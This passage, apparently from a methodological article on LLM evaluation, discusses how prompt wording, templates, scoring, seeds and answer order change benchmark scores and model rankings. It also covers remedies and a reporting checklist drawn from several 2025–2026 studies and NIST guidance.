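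DeepSeek-R1-7B has the largest spread on every dataset. The 32-token limit may have cut off its reasoning before it reached an answer under some of the four prompts but not others. Ku's results fit this inference. The 7B distillation in that study could write out its reasoning in full, and its accuracy under the three prompts was 56.7%, 57.9% and 56.6%. But Ku used different questions and prompts, so only a rerun of the audit with a higher limit would show whether the limit caused the spread.

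Kostić and colleagues tested more models across a much wider range of sizes, from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy when synonyms replaced the original words, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of size and the loss. On SQuAD and on AMEGA, a set of clinical cases, larger models lost less, with correlations of -0.47 and -0.67 respectively.

Which model lost more accuracy on MMLU depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the model's margin above chance. Models that start near chance have few points to lose. GPT-OSS-120B lost 9.7 points and Gemma-3-1B lost 2.7, but GPT-OSS started 61.1 points above the 25% expected from random guessing, while Gemma started only 13.8 above it. Gemma therefore lost a larger share of its margin (20%, compared with 16% for GPT-OSS).

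### Dividing the variance between questions and prompts

The spread can miss changes that cancel out. Romanou and colleagues avoid this in Brittlebench by looking at each question's results. They write $Y$ for the result, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, $D$ for the question and $P$ for the version of the prompt. The total variance then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\bigr)}_{\text{between questions}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\bigr]}_{\text{between prompts, same question}}.$$

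The first part is large if some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard, and the second is large if the model answers the same question correctly under some prompts and incorrectly under others. Here is an invented example with four questions and four prompts.

| Question | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Variance across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
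| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The variance of the four means is 0.125. The average of the last column is also 0.125, and the two add up to the total variance of 0.25. The brittleness score is the prompt part of the variance divided by the total, or 50%. Every prompt has an accuracy of 0.50, so the spread in accuracy across prompts is zero, even though half the variance lies between prompts.

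Prompts accounted for about half of the variance in most of the six open-weight models, which come from the Llama and Qwen families. The share was lower in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but still above a quarter. Across benchmarks, the share was over half on MMLU and GPQA and lower on the other four. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar competence on MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in robustness. Guessing could also help explain the high share on GPQA, because the test is hard and almost any edit could change the answer of a model with no clear preference.

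These shares are upper limits on the effect of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so any randomness in the answers counts as prompt variance. A model that answered questions 2 and 3 at random could produce the matrix above without reacting to the prompt. The score also rises with harsher edits, so evaluators can use it to compare models tested on the same edits, but it isn't a fixed property of a model. It can also understate instability, because it doesn't count a switch from one wrong answer to another.

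### Typos, paraphrases and frontier models

Romanou and colleagues made 15 kinds of edit, in four groups: edits to words, such as typos and extra spaces; padding, with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text; added text, such as personas and emotional appeals; and paraphrases of the question. The table shows the loss in percentage points from the worst edit in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

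| Model | Edits to words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

The last column averages only the worst-case losses. Across all 15 edits in the detailed results, the average loss is 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 for GPT-5.

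By default, the typo test gave each word a 50% chance of getting a typo, which makes a question much harder to read than an ordinary user's message. The paraphrase column is more relevant to an evaluator choosing between two cleanly written templates, although its edits also apply to the question and not to the instruction. Claude's loss of 0.38 points from paraphrases is negligible.

GPT-5's loss of 5.66 points needs more explanation. All three kinds of paraphrase lowered its accuracy by between 4.6 and 5.7 points, and every other edit except padding lowered it by at least 3.5. Even adding spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.68 points, compared with 0.19 for Claude. Losses this uniform could come from real fragility or from something the runs had in common, such as missing answers. Running the original questions again would help to tell which. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning.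 In Ku's test, its accuracy stayed between 98.6% and 98.8% under all three prompts, but that test didn't change the questions, and scores so close to 100% leave little room to vary.

Both frontier models date from 2025. Few tests cover later models, and those tests measure slightly different things. In *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 77 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74 on paraphrased questions, ahead of a retrieval system that had led the main comparison. Claude may have benefited from having written the paraphrases, and the paraphrased sets included questions outside the main comparison. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) tested models as recent as GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 and found that rewording the prompt changed their scores. But those scores count how many features of an imagined creature differ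 from Earth animals, so they don't directly measure accuracy.

### When a ranking of models changes

In Brittlebench, a single edit changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This counts any change, even a single swap between neighbouring models, which leaves Spearman's correlation between the rankings at 0.94. Without solved examples, the average correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases and as low as 0.63 for added line breaks.

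Rank swaps between models with similar scores can also be noise. Suppose model X scores 0.80 under prompt A and 0.74 under prompt B, while model Y scores 0.78 and 0.77, so the lead changes from X to Y. Testing whether X is more sensitive to the prompt requires comparing the two losses directly, because X's loss of 0.06 can be significant and Y's loss of 0.01 not significant without the two losses differing significantly from each other. If each loss has a standard error of 0.019 and the errors are independent, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.027 and an interval from about -0.002 to 0.102, which includes zero, so the data don't establish that the models react differently.

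With real results, the evaluator can subtract one model's change from the other's on each question and apply the paired bootstrap to the differences. The evaluator can also use the same resamples to count how often X leads Y under each prompt. If X leads in 85% of resamples under A and Y leads in 90% under B, both leads and the reversal remain uncertain.

Whether a prompt edit changes the ranking of models depends as much on how far apart their scores are as on the edit. Kostić and colleagues ranked 23 models before and after replacing words with synonyms, and again after changing only sentence structure. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Synonyms lowered average MMLU accuracy by 7.72 points and new sentence structures lowered it by 1.64, but tau was 0.98 and 0.99 respectively.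 With 253 pairs, a tau of 0.98 means only two or three changed order. Nearly all the models lost accuracy, and their original scores ranged from 13% to 86%.

On SQuAD, changing sentence structure lowered the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the stored answer, by 2.72 points, but tau fell to 0.87, meaning about 16 pairs of models switched order. Kostić and colleagues attribute the less stable rankings to more complex tasks. Sample size could also explain some of the instability, because they used 1,000 questions from SQuAD and 15,858 from MMLU, and many of the SQuAD scores were close together.

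Some synonyms also changed more than the wording. In one of the paper's examples, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". The question tests whether the model knows the name of Maslow's theory, and the new option no longer contains that name. Some of the 7.72-point drop therefore comes from damaged questions.

### When a ranking of prompts changes

Evaluators also rank prompts, usually to pick the best one. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks and tested them on three small instruct models. They drew five random subsets of 50, 100 or 200 questions and ranked the prompts on each. They used greedy decoding, so differences between the rankings came mainly from which questions were drawn.

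Phi-3-mini's prompt rankings on five 200-question subsets of GSM8K had an average correlation of 0.91 between subsets, but only two of the ten pairs of subsets agreed on the best prompt. On MMLU, Mistral-7B had a different best prompt on each of five 200-question subsets. Rankings can correlate strongly and still disagree on the best prompt because the correlation mostly reflects the gap between good and bad prompts, while the best few are nearly equal. At an accuracy of 0.60, 200 questions give a standard error of 0.035, which is too large to separate prompts that differ by one or two percentage points.

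Du and colleagues tried to make the choice more reliable by penalising prompts whose scores varied. With mean score $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over $K$ subsets, they picked the prompt with the highest

$$\bar{s}-z\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where $z$, set to 1, controls the penalty. They chose a prompt on four subsets and tested it on the fifth. Compared with picking the highest mean, the rule did better in six of 18 settings, worse in four and equally well in eight. The largest gain, from 0.228 to 0.312, came from Qwen2.5-7B on subsets of 50 GSM8K questions, where accuracy varied by about 0.13 between subsets. The rule may help a little when scores are very noisy, but these results don't show a dependable advantage.

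The winning prompt's score is also too high on average, because it won partly by chance. If 20 prompts all had a true accuracy of 0.80 and each was tested on a different set of 200 questions, the best would score about 0.85. The bias is smaller, but still present, when all prompts are tested on the same questions. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another avoids this bias.

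## Deciding what the evaluation may claim

The same results can be enough to support one claim about a model but not another. The table lists five common claims and the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model scores X under this prompt | The exact template and scorer |
| Model A beats model B | The same order under every variant tested, by more than noise |
| The model cannot do the task | Failure with the best prompt the evaluator could find |
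| The model is safe to deploy | Results on prompts that users write, including the worst of them |
| The model is well calibrated | The type of confidence and the full procedure for measuring it |

### Evidence for each claim

An evaluation can report a model's score under one stated prompt without testing other prompts. The score misleads readers only if they take it as a property of the model alone, so the prompt has to appear beside it.

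When comparing models, the evaluator has to decide whether they should all get the same prompt. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises independent evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to always use the same scoring rules for every model. It advises using the same prompt too if the aim is to learn how models respond to a particular prompt, but finding out what each model can do may take a different prompt for each. Claiming that model A beats model B under the same prompt is therefore different from claiming that A beats B when each gets the prompt that works best for it.

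No number of failed prompts can prove that a model cannot do a task, because a single success with another prompt would refute the claim. When every prompt fails, the evaluator can only report how many they tried and how they chose them. They also need to rule out a scoring fault, like the one that put five capable models below chance on ARC-Challenge.

Searching for a good prompt leaves fewer questions for the final score. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning the prompt and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. At an accuracy of 0.80, scoring 125 questions instead of all 500 doubles the standard error from 0.018 to 0.036. A large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

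Test prompts should resemble real use if the evaluation makes a claim about deployment, but even a random sample of users' prompts can miss a wording that makes the model fail. If 5% of wordings do so and the evaluator tests 20, the sample has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Reducing that chance to 5% requires testing 59 wordings.

Accuracy is also too narrow a measure of safety. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that accuracy counts a badly formatted result and a deleted database equally. An accuracy of 90% may be enough if a person checks the output, but not if the system acts alone.

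A claim about calibration applies only to the procedure that produced the confidence values. If a system will use token confidence to decide whether to give its own answer, Kim and Kang recommend measuring that confidence and setting the threshold under the prompt that produces the answer. Token confidence in the same answers differed so much between their prompts that a threshold of 0.5 would have very different effects. A threshold set on a model's own answers also doesn't carry over to answers from another source.

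### The ranking of two models on SST-2

Karmakar and Chatterjee's results for Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini show how a comparison can depend on the template. The table gives both models' accuracy on the same 500 film reviews.

| Summary | Gemma-3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the baseline, three-shot and bare-cue templates | 0.923 | 0.921 |
| Moved instruction | 0.488 | 0.860 |
| Mean of all four templates | 0.814 | 0.906 |
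| Best of the four templates | 0.944 | 0.944 |

Both models scored lowest on the moved template. Adding each model's spread to that score gives its best score, which is 0.944 for both (0.488 + 0.456 for Gemma and 0.860 + 0.084 for Phi). An evaluator who reported each model's best score would find a tie, but one who averaged all four templates would put Phi nine points ahead.

The difference of 0.002 under the usual templates is one review in 500, although a real difference of two or three points could go undetected in a sample of this size. The difference between their losses is much larger, at 0.435 − 0.061 = 0.374. If the two errors are independent, the published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.027 for this difference, and so an interval from 0.32 to 0.43. Sampling error therefore can't explain why Gemma lost more.

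A scoring fault could explain why Gemma scored lower than Phi under the moved template. To match Phi's score, Gemma would need to have answered correctly in 186 of the 256 replies that the scorer marked wrong, or 73%. That would be a very high failure rate for the scorer, but the rate may have been similar on ARC-Challenge with step-by-step reasoning. There, the regex raised Gemma's score by 280 questions, which is 70% of the 401 replies that the original scorer had marked wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee report re-scored accuracy only for ARC-Challenge, so we don't know whether a scoring fault explains the gap on SST-2.

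An honest report could read:

On 500 SST-2 reviews, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini averaged 0.923 and 0.921 accuracy across three prompt templates. With a fourth template, which moved and reworded the instruction, they scored 0.488 and 0.860. It is unknown whether Gemma chose the wrong labels or the scorer rejected correct answers.

These results would justify choosing Phi for software that uses the fourth template and reads replies by the same rule, because a reply that the software rejects is useless even if it's right. They don't show that Phi is better at judging sentiment or less sensitive to an instruction's position.

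Karmakar and Chatterjee overgeneralize when they write that instruction placement changes accuracy by up to 0.47, more than any substitution of one model for another. In their own data, the distilled DeepSeek model scored at most 0.084 on SST-2 under one of the four templates, while Phi-4-mini scored at least 0.860 under all of them. Replacing one model with the other under that template therefore changes accuracy by at least 0.776.

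### How evaluation design can inflate a score

An evaluator can also raise a score through choices that leave the instruction unchanged. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu and colleagues measured how several of these choices affect the scores of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

**Position of the correct option.** Some evaluation programs always put the correct answer to a GPQA-Diamond question at A. Zhu and colleagues found that this gave higher scores than putting it at B, C or D. Changing the order of the options or the position of the answer usually changed scores by more than five percentage points.

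Their standard set-up also put the correct answer at A, and its scores were 2.2 to 6.5 points above DeepSeek's official results for the same four models. Other settings may have contributed to that gap. Randomising the position of the correct answer prevents a model from gaining by favouring one letter.

**Number of runs.** The 2024 AIME set has only 30 problems, and these models sample their answers at random. Some runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 6 problems (20.0%) and others solved 13 (43.3%). Its average over 64 runs was 31.2%, so reporting only a good run could overstate its average accuracy by about 12 points.

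Zhu and colleagues propose choosing the number of runs $N$ from the standard deviation $s$ between runs and the largest acceptable error $\epsilon$:

$$N\ge\left(\frac{z\,s}{\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

They calculated that, at 90% confidence ($z = 1.645$), this model needs 93 runs to bring the error within one percentage point. That implies a standard deviation of about 5.9 points, so the margin for a single run is almost ten points. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the four models needed only 14 to 28 runs. Extra runs reduce prediction noise but not the data noise from having just 30 problems.

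**Random seed.** The seed is the number that initializes the random sampling of tokens. With certain seeds, some small models matched or beat larger ones on a benchmark. A developer who tried several seeds and published only the best result would overstate the model's ability, because the score would partly reflect luck.

**Dataset version and hardware.** Some versions of AIME describe the figures in drawing code, and others leave out some or all of the figures. Scores differed by up to 3.9 points between versions and were usually higher when the figures were complete. Splitting a model across two processors changed scores by less than two points.

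The study's subtitle accuses developers of "strategic overclaiming", but the experiments show how much a score can change, not why a developer chose a setting. Zhu and colleagues' remedy works whatever the developer's motive. Anyone who claims an improvement should rerun the older model under the same conditions instead of copying its published score.

### When rewording changes a medical answer

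In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested five small models on 600 medical questions, each in five wordings. These were the original, a formal version, a simplified version such as a patient might write, a roleplay version that told the model to answer as a physician, and a direct version with only the question and options. The table shows the four instruct models' accuracy on 200 questions based on the US medical licensing examination.

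| Model | Original | Formal | Simplified | Roleplay | Direct | Same response to all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 44.5% | 44.5% | 42.5% | 26.5% | 48.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 47.5% | 44.5% | 46.0% | 47.0% | 43.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 63.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 41.5% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 50.5% | 41.0% |

Llama 3.2's accuracy varied by only four points across phrasings, but its response changed with the wording on 65% of the questions. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average, so average scores alone would make the model seem stable. A person who asks a question once could still get a different response depending on how they word it.

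Gemma 2 was the most consistent model and one of the least accurate. It gave the same response to all five wordings on 63.5% of questions, but its most common response was right on only 40.0%. Even if we subtract the 2.1% of replies with no valid answer, Gemma 2 must have chosen the same wrong option all five times on at least 21% of questions. A user who rephrased one of those questions to check the answer would gain false confidence in it.

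Hariprasad's conclusion that roleplay lowered accuracy for every model and dataset does not match the study's own results. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, Llama 3.2 was most accurate with roleplay (65.0%).

Phi-3 Mini's roleplay score on the licensing questions was 21.5 points below its direct score, but the gap may partly reflect scoring. Replies could contain at most ten tokens, and 10.5% of the model's replies across the five wordings had no valid answer. If most of those replies came from the roleplay wording, they could account for the whole gap.

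The study shows that a claim about clinical use needs evidence on individual answers as well as average accuracy. It used test questions rather than consultations, so it doesn't measure harm to patients.

### Remedies for a fragile result

If a result depends on the prompt, the evaluator should first check the scorer. They can then limit the claim, summarise results across several prompts or make the system less dependent on the prompt.

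| Remedy | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim to one template | None | No evidence about other prompts |
| Report the mean over several templates | One full run per template | A good mean can hide a template that fails |
| Report the worst template | One full run per template | The result depends on which templates the evaluator tried |
| Batch calibration | Almost none | Needs label probabilities and fairly balanced labels |
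| Template ensemble | One model call per template for every answer, also in use | One bad template can lower accuracy |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Several model calls per answer | Ranked last in a comparison of methods |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Training data and computing | Rarely made the model less sensitive |

If an application will always use the same template, it is enough to limit the claim to that template. For a question about typical users, the evaluator can report the mean across templates, provided the templates resemble what those users write. In the SST-2 example, Gemma's mean of 0.814 is far from its score under any of the four templates, so the evaluator should publish the separate scores too. NAAIMES recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. The evaluator should retest the worst prompt on new questions, as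 with the best prompt.

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compared the last four remedies in the table on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. It tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and varied only the prompt's format, such as capitals, spacing and option labels. The baseline was an ordinary prompt containing two solved examples.

Batch calibration did best among the methods that need no training. Like contextual calibration, it corrects a prompt's bias towards certain labels, but it estimates the bias from a batch of real inputs. For each input, it subtracts each label's average log-probability over the batch from that label's log-probability. The method raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly reduced the spread for six.

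Batch calibration can fail when one label really is more common. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on every review in a batch, and 90% of the reviews are positive. The average log-probability is then much higher for "positive" than for "negative", so subtracting each label's average raises the cut-off for "positive" from 0.50 to about 0.85. The model would label a positive review as negative if it gave "positive" a probability of 0.80. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one class 90% of the data, batch calibration fell from second to third in average rank among the five approaches.

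Template ensembles average the label probabilities from several templates. They reduced the spread for four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one poor template could pull down the average. A majority vote over the answers avoids some of this problem and doesn't require access to probabilities. On ten tasks, voting reduced GPT-4.1's average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8, with almost no change in accuracy. Both models are now old, and the tests didn't include moved or missing instructions.

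Fine-tuning produced the highest accuracy, but it reduced the spread for only one model and increased it for another. When the training data came from a different source, accuracy fell below that of the ordinary prompt.

All four methods change the system under test. A score from a vote over ten templates measures the model and the vote together, so it supports a claim about deployment only if the deployed system also makes ten calls and counts the votes.

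### Official guidance and developers' reports

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on benchmark testing, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results.

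Princeton University's comment quotes the draft's warning that the analysis may "not statistically account for factors such as prompt format", although these factors can introduce random or systematic variation. It also quotes the draft's note that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The draft discusses sensitivity analyses and asks evaluators to qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers want it to also ask evaluators to report how performance changes when they reword the input.

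In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST analysed 22 commercial models on three benchmarks with generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can divide the variation in scores by source. An evaluator could use the same method to estimate how much of the variation comes from the prompt template.

NAAIMES asks evaluators to document every change to a prompt during tuning, with the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also asks them to keep the full inputs and outputs, the templates and the scoring settings. Interpreting results is outside its scope, so it offers little help in deciding how strong a claim the evidence allows.

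Developers' own reports often give less information. Karmakar and Chatterjee say that the reports published with small open-weight models, including the Phi, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, mainly cover accuracy under a single prompt, instruction following, safety and efficiency. They add that these reports rarely include both calibration and robustness to prompts for the same models and examples, though this is their reading of the literature and not a systematic count.

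### A reporting checklist

Karmakar and Chatterjee focus their recommendations on accuracy and verbal confidence, while Kim and Kang give more detail on token confidence. The checklist below combines the two. Its last row adds settings that Zhu and colleagues found to affect scores.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full template and chat template, including the instruction's position; for single-sentence classification, results with at least one other position |
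| Answer and scorer | Decoding settings, the exact scoring rule and the complete replies |
| Robustness | Accuracy under each of a fixed set of variants, with the spread |
| Token confidence | The prompt under which it was read, where the answer starts, how token probabilities were combined and whether they were normalised |
| Verbal confidence | Results for two differently built requests, the parse rate in every cell and the rule for excluding cells |
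| Supplied answers | The source and exact wording of any answer the model had to rate |
| Calibration | ECE and its bins, AUROC, and mean confidence minus accuracy |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for each comparison |
| Run settings | Number of runs, seeds, dataset version, option order, software and hardware |

The intervals matter most when an evaluator claims that one kind of confidence is better than another. In Kim and Kang's AUROC results, the better kind changed between two prompts in 13 of 20 model-dataset combinations, but the intervals supported only eight of those reversals. Kim and Kang recommend naming a better kind only when the intervals under both prompts exclude zero.
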